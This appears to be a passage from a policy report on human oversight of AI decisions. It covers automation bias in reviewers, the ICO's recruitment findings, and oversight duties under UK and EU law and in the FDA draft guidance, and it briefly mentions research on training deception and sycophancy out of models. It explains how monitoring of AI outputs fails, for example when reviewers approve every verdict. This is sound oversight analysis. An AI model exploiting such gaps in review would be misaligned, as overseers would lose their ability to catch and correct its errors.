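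The study also cannot rule out that the models had learned people's misreadings, because such models would match people well and struggle with the same texts. The three students wrote the study and had similar training, so they may have shared assumptions too. An AI model helped draft most of the instructions, which could have made them easier for other models to follow, although the main findings held for three studies with their original instructions.

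Human labels remain the right standard when the question is about people's opinions. If a company wants to know whether customers find its chatbot polite, an automated judge that disagrees with representative customers is wrong by definition. People also have to decide what the rubric should count as harm, and how much harm is acceptable.

The case for treating the panel's verdict as correct is much weaker for factual questions on which the model knows more than the reviewers. Whether two medicines share an ingredient doesn't depend on how many shop assistants notice it. When the judge and the panel disagree on such a question, the chain should investigate before counting the disagreement against the judge. A senior pharmacist could read both verdicts and their reasons, without knowing which came from the AI, and look up the facts to find the cases where the judge was right and the panel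 wrong. The chain would still need to check some of the answers on which they agreed. The method works only while an expert can follow the argument.

### Outcomes and checkable proofs

Evaluations can sometimes use results instead of reviewers' opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments, an ability close to the one *TASTE* examines, but it compares the results of those choices. At least two human experts attempt each research task with the same computing power, time limit and AI model for writing code, and the best human attempt becomes the standard. A system can therefore do well with an unfashionable choice if the choice works.

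Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, also used measured results. They had AI agents propose ways to train ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, out of models. They scored each method by how much it reduced the fault on public tests, so nobody had to judge whether a proposal sounded promising. Anthropic, which published the work, cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and people still have to decide whether they are good proxies.

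Outcomes are less useful to the pharmacy chain. Serious harm is rare, it may appear long after the conversation, and the customer may never connect it with the chatbot's advice. In live checking, the chain also can't use outcomes to decide whether to release an answer, because they are known only after the customer has taken the medicine. Outcomes can still help the chain improve its rubric, for example if several customers report the same reaction.

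A checkable proof avoids the delay. In mathematics and some kinds of software, a program called a proof checker can verify every step of an argument against fixed rules, even if no reviewer could have come close to finding the proof. A person still has to confirm that the statement proved is the one that matters, because a program proved never to crash could still calculate the wrong dose.

Most advice about medicines can't be proved correct in this way, but software can check parts of it. A program could compare the ingredients of every product the chatbot recommends with those of the medicines the customer mentions. It would have flagged the paracetamol answer that both shop assistants passed, if someone had known to include that check.

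## Review of live decisions: experiments, regulators' findings and legal duties

In live checking, the reviewer usually sees the AI's verdict before giving their own. Suppose the pharmacy chain now uses an automated judge to mark each new chatbot answer safe or unsafe, and a pharmacist confirms or overrules the mark before anything reaches the customer. The pharmacists' rate of agreement with the judge is almost useless as a measure of the quality of their work, though the chain will probably want to show it to a regulator.

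### Why agreement with the AI is no evidence of quality

Suppose the automated judge is wrong about 50 of 1,000 answers. A pharmacist who approves every verdict unread agrees with the judge 100% of the time and is right 95% of the time, but catches none of the 50 mistakes. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't reveal the problem, because copying every verdict gives a kappa of 1.

A careful pharmacist might catch 40 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly overrule 19 of the 950 correct verdicts. Another might overrule the same number of verdicts, 59, at random, perhaps to appear diligent.

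| Pharmacist | Agreement with the judge | Final verdicts that are right | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 95.0% | 0 of 50 |
| Reads carefully | 94.1% | 97.1% | 40 of 50 |
| Overrules at random | 94.1% | 89.7% | About 3 of 50 |

The best and worst pharmacists have the same agreement rate, so frequent overruling is no better evidence of good review than frequent approval.

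A reviewer can also catch most of the AI's mistakes and still increase the total. If the careful pharmacist had wrongly overruled 5% of the correct verdicts instead of 2%, that would have added about 48 new mistakes to the 10 missed ones, for a total of about 58, compared with the 50 the judge made alone. The chain may accept this, because withholding a safe answer is usually less serious than releasing a dangerous one, but it needs to know both how many mistakes its reviewers miss and how many they add.

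A rule based on agreement can even reward inattention. If the AI in Utah's prescription programme were wrong about 12 of the first 250 requests, a physician who caught 10 of the errors would bring agreement down to 96%, below the 98% the programme needs to advance. The programme would advance if the physician instead approved every request without reading it.

### An experiment on deference to AI

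*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts correct an AI's mistakes as readily as a person's. The researchers asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. They gave the teachers a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved a 2. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system.

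They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the deserved one. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be three points off in either version.

| Suggested grade | Average error, colleague's label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

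The paper's main result is that the error was 22% larger when a harsh grade carried the AI label. The 22% is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by 1.38, and its interval runs from about 8% to 36%. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' age, experience, subject, county and other characteristics. Without it, the averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 22% measures how far off the grades were, not how many more teachers missed the mistake.

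The label made no significant difference for lenient grades. But the interval includes a rise of 0.30, so this result alone can't rule out the same effect. When the researchers analysed the two versions together, they did find a significant difference between them.

The label explains only a small part of the error. Teachers who thought the harsh grade came from a colleague were still 1.38 points off on average, almost half of the original three-point error. For lenient grades, nearly two-thirds of the original error remained. Every teacher saw a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion and how much from the teachers' usual marking habits, such as giving credit for effort.

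Unlike the shop assistants who passed the paracetamol answer, the teachers had a list of the right answers, so more subject knowledge would not have helped them much. The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clear among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate and among those confident with technology, but small and not significant among teachers without these characteristics. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons because some of the intervals overlap, but there is no sign that more education reduced the effect.

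The researchers attribute the deference mainly to a belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less convincing, because teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions. They also gave these ratings after grading the work, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

The setting was also artificial. No real student was affected, each teacher graded one exercise, and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. People might take more care when a mistake has consequences, or less care when they have 200 cases to finish in a day.

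*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module based on the experiment, cites two studies that bear on whether it would help to warn reviewers not to trust the AI too much. In one, by Beck and colleagues, people who were more sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. In the other, a preprint by Puppart and Aru, a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. If both findings hold up, sceptical reviewers are useful, but a short training session may not make reviewers more sceptical.

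### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Making reviewers record their own verdict before they see the AI's may be a stronger safeguard. The experiment with teachers did not test this, and the earlier evidence is mixed. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators who saw an AI model's suggestions often adopted them, which is a reason to hide the suggestions at first. But in Hwang and colleagues' study, scientists gave their own answer first and still rarely kept it once they saw that the automated judge's was different.

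Judging first therefore doesn't stop people from giving in later, but it preserves their original verdicts, so the organisation can count how often reviewers changed them and check whether the changes were right.

The potential gain is large if the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose the automated judge is right about 95% of answers and a pharmacist working alone is right about 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 140 of 1,000 answers and both be wrong about only 5. A senior pharmacist who settled the 140 disagreements correctly would reduce the number of wrong verdicts from the judge's 50 to 5. More errors would remain if the judge and the pharmacist tended to make the same mistakes, and the chain would have to pay for a pharmacist to read all 1,000 answers in full and a senior pharmacist to rule on 140 of them.

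Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports on a British trial in which universities and colleges used AI to mark students' work. The trial's initial results suggest that AI may not save academics any time in the long run if they stay in charge of the marking, which could remove much of the reason for using it.

A cheaper option is to hide the AI judge's verdict on a random tenth of the answers. If a pharmacist disagrees with the judge on 8% of these but on only 2% of the rest, then seeing the verdict changes the pharmacist's decisions. The chain could then have a senior pharmacist recheck a sample from each group to find out whether seeing the verdict improves those decisions.

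### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. Most of the employers believed the software only supported human decisions, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that they were in practice using it to make decisions automatically.

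Employers generally told the ICO that hiring managers had to review the scores and choose by hand who went forward. But employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

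Suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool marks 700 of them red. Spending five minutes on each red application would take about 58 hours, so the shortcut is easy to understand. But if 5% of the red labels are wrong, an employer who takes it rejects 35 suitable people. The manager may notice an unsuitable green candidate at interview, but won't discover that the 35 were suitable, because they never get the chance to do the job well. These mistakes are also harsh, and the AI label made teachers defer more to harsh mistakes.

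The pharmacy chain faces the opposite risk. If its pharmacists read only the answers that the judge marks unsafe, they will keep good answers from being blocked but never see dangerous ones that the judge passes.

The ICO's findings are good evidence that this problem exists, but they do not show how common it is. The published account omits the number of employers concerned and the number of suitable candidates they lost. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

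Organisations describe their own oversight in much more reassuring terms. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government study in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment inquiry would probably have given similar answers.

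The same doubt applies to official figures on automated decisions. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handled digital personal data reported making such decisions. The ICO infers that many systems still involve people to some degree. But if employers wrongly describe automated rejections as decision support, the 1% may leave out some businesses that make automated decisions.

### The UK test and the status of the guidance

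Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection law, the UK GDPR, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament added this wording through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

For a hiring manager, authority could mean being allowed to advance a candidate the tool rated red without asking anyone. Discretion could mean being free to consider a CV or reference that the tool ignored, and competence could mean knowing the job and the tool well enough to recognise a bad score. A manager might have all three and still reject people without thinking, so the ICO also requires the manager to really consider whether the automated result was appropriate. Helping to design the scoring system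 beforehand doesn't count, because no candidate has applied yet.

Whether human involvement is meaningful determines which rules apply. If a significant decision is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation to explain it to the person affected, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a human reviewer. An organisation with meaningful human involvement in every decision avoids these duties. Organisations therefore have an incentive to describe their managers as decision-makers. If that description is false, rejected candidates get neither meaningful human review nor the Article 22C safeguards.

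ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that when someone challenges a decision made through automated decision-making (ADM), the human reviewer should be suitably trained and qualified, have access to all the relevant data, consider any new evidence from the person and be able to change the outcome. The organisation should keep a record of how it reviewed the decision. Spot checks don't satisfy this duty, because the person affected has the right to start the review. A random audit of candidates rated red would help an employer measure its error rate, but would not give a rejected applicant the review they asked for.

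The draft also tells organisations to monitor the results of these reviews, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the AI system. Investigating reviewers who almost never change anything would be just as useful, because their system may be excellent or they may be approving everything. Challenged decisions are also an unusual sample. If 20 of the 700 rejected candidates complain and the reviewer reverses 5 of the rejections, the employer still knows little about the other 680.

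Article 22A is law, but the ICO published this guidance on 31 March 2026 as a draft for consultation, so the details could change before the final version. The central idea is less likely to change, because the ICO had already rejected token human involvement under the old law and the new article contains the same principle.

### The EU's duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act sets rules for people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. Whether the pharmacy chain's chatbot counts as high-risk would depend on its intended purpose.

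Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop these systems. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
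- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection if warnings do little to change behaviour. A provider could display a reminder on every screen, and users could still approve everything.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

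The second reviewer helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes as the first. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If both tend to trust the system in the same difficult cases, the figure could be close to 20%. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how much the reviewers' mistakes overlap.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, has the same wording. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs include the reviewer's actions, they could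 show that a manager rejected 300 applicants in ten minutes. A candidate who complains after a year might find that the employer has deleted the logs.

Organisations may underestimate what they need to prove. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence that they have assigned oversight properly. This is a practitioner's impression, not a survey finding. A chart shows who is responsible for oversight but not whether they can do it.

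None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
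| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An employer that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could therefore avoid these duties indefinitely, unless the employer is a public authority.

The same regulation weakened the broader duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support it, but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Once Article 26 applies, it will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems.

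### The US draft on medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance on medical devices that use AI covers a different group, the experts who often supply the *reference standard* for testing a device. This is the set of diagnoses or labels that the manufacturer treats as correct, so the experts' mistakes can make a good device look bad or a bad one look good.

The draft recommends that the device's labelling describe the criteria or expertise behind the reference standard, for both the data used to develop the AI and the data used to test it. A hospital could then see, for example, whether specialists or general doctors had decided which scans showed a tumour. The draft also recommends confidence intervals for all estimates of the device's performance.

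The list of items for the labelling does not include how often those experts agreed with one another. A confidence interval for a device's accuracy normally treats the reference standard as correct, so if two specialists would have classified 10% of the scans differently, the interval leaves that uncertainty out. The agency may still be interested in agreement, because the labelling is only one part of what a manufacturer submits.

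The draft also says manufacturers should tell the FDA who will interpret the device's output, what qualifications and training those people need, and how much the device automates compared with existing care. This information helps the agency judge whether the planned human check is realistic, but it doesn't measure how well people carry it out.

The FDA issued the draft in January 2025, marked as non-binding and not for implementation. A list of the agency's priorities places the final version on the B-list, below the most urgent documents. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

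### Which duties require competence, influence or measured agreement

| Rule | Competence | Real influence | Agreement between reviewers, or calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14 | The system must help overseers understand it | Overseers must be able to override or stop it | Not required |
| EU Article 14, remote biometric identification | Two competent, trained people | No action unless both confirm the match | Two verdicts, but no measure of agreement |
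| EU Article 26 | Competence, training and support | Authority | Not required |
| UK Article 22A, as the ICO interprets it | Competence to change the decision | Influence before the decision takes effect, with authority and discretion | Not required |
| UK Article 22C, with the ICO's draft guidance | Suitable training and qualifications | Power to change the outcome | Records and monitoring of results only |
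| FDA draft, labelling | Expertise behind the reference standard | Not relevant to labelling data | Not among the listed items |

Every row includes competence, but no rule specifies how an organisation should prove it. The EU and UK rules also require the reviewer to have some power over the outcome. The UK test is the strictest because it examines whether a person actually considered each decision. The EU articles focus on whether the person was able and allowed to intervene. A manager who only glances at red candidates could still have every ability that Article 14 lists.

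Neither the EU articles nor the ICO's tests require an organisation to measure agreement between its reviewers or to keep their standards steady over time. Lawmakers could reasonably leave agreement coefficients out of the law, because a small employer may have only one hiring manager, and a fixed minimum could encourage reviewers to copy each other or the AI.

A requirement to test reviewers with known-answer items would fit live checking better. Each month, the pharmacy chain could add 50 wrong answers that appear to have passed the judge, keep them from reaching customers, and record how many each pharmacist catches. Catching 40 would show that a pharmacist was both competent and attentive, and a falling score would be a sign that the standard had slipped.

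The EU could still add something similar. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the postponement gives it time to specify what counts as evidence of competent oversight.
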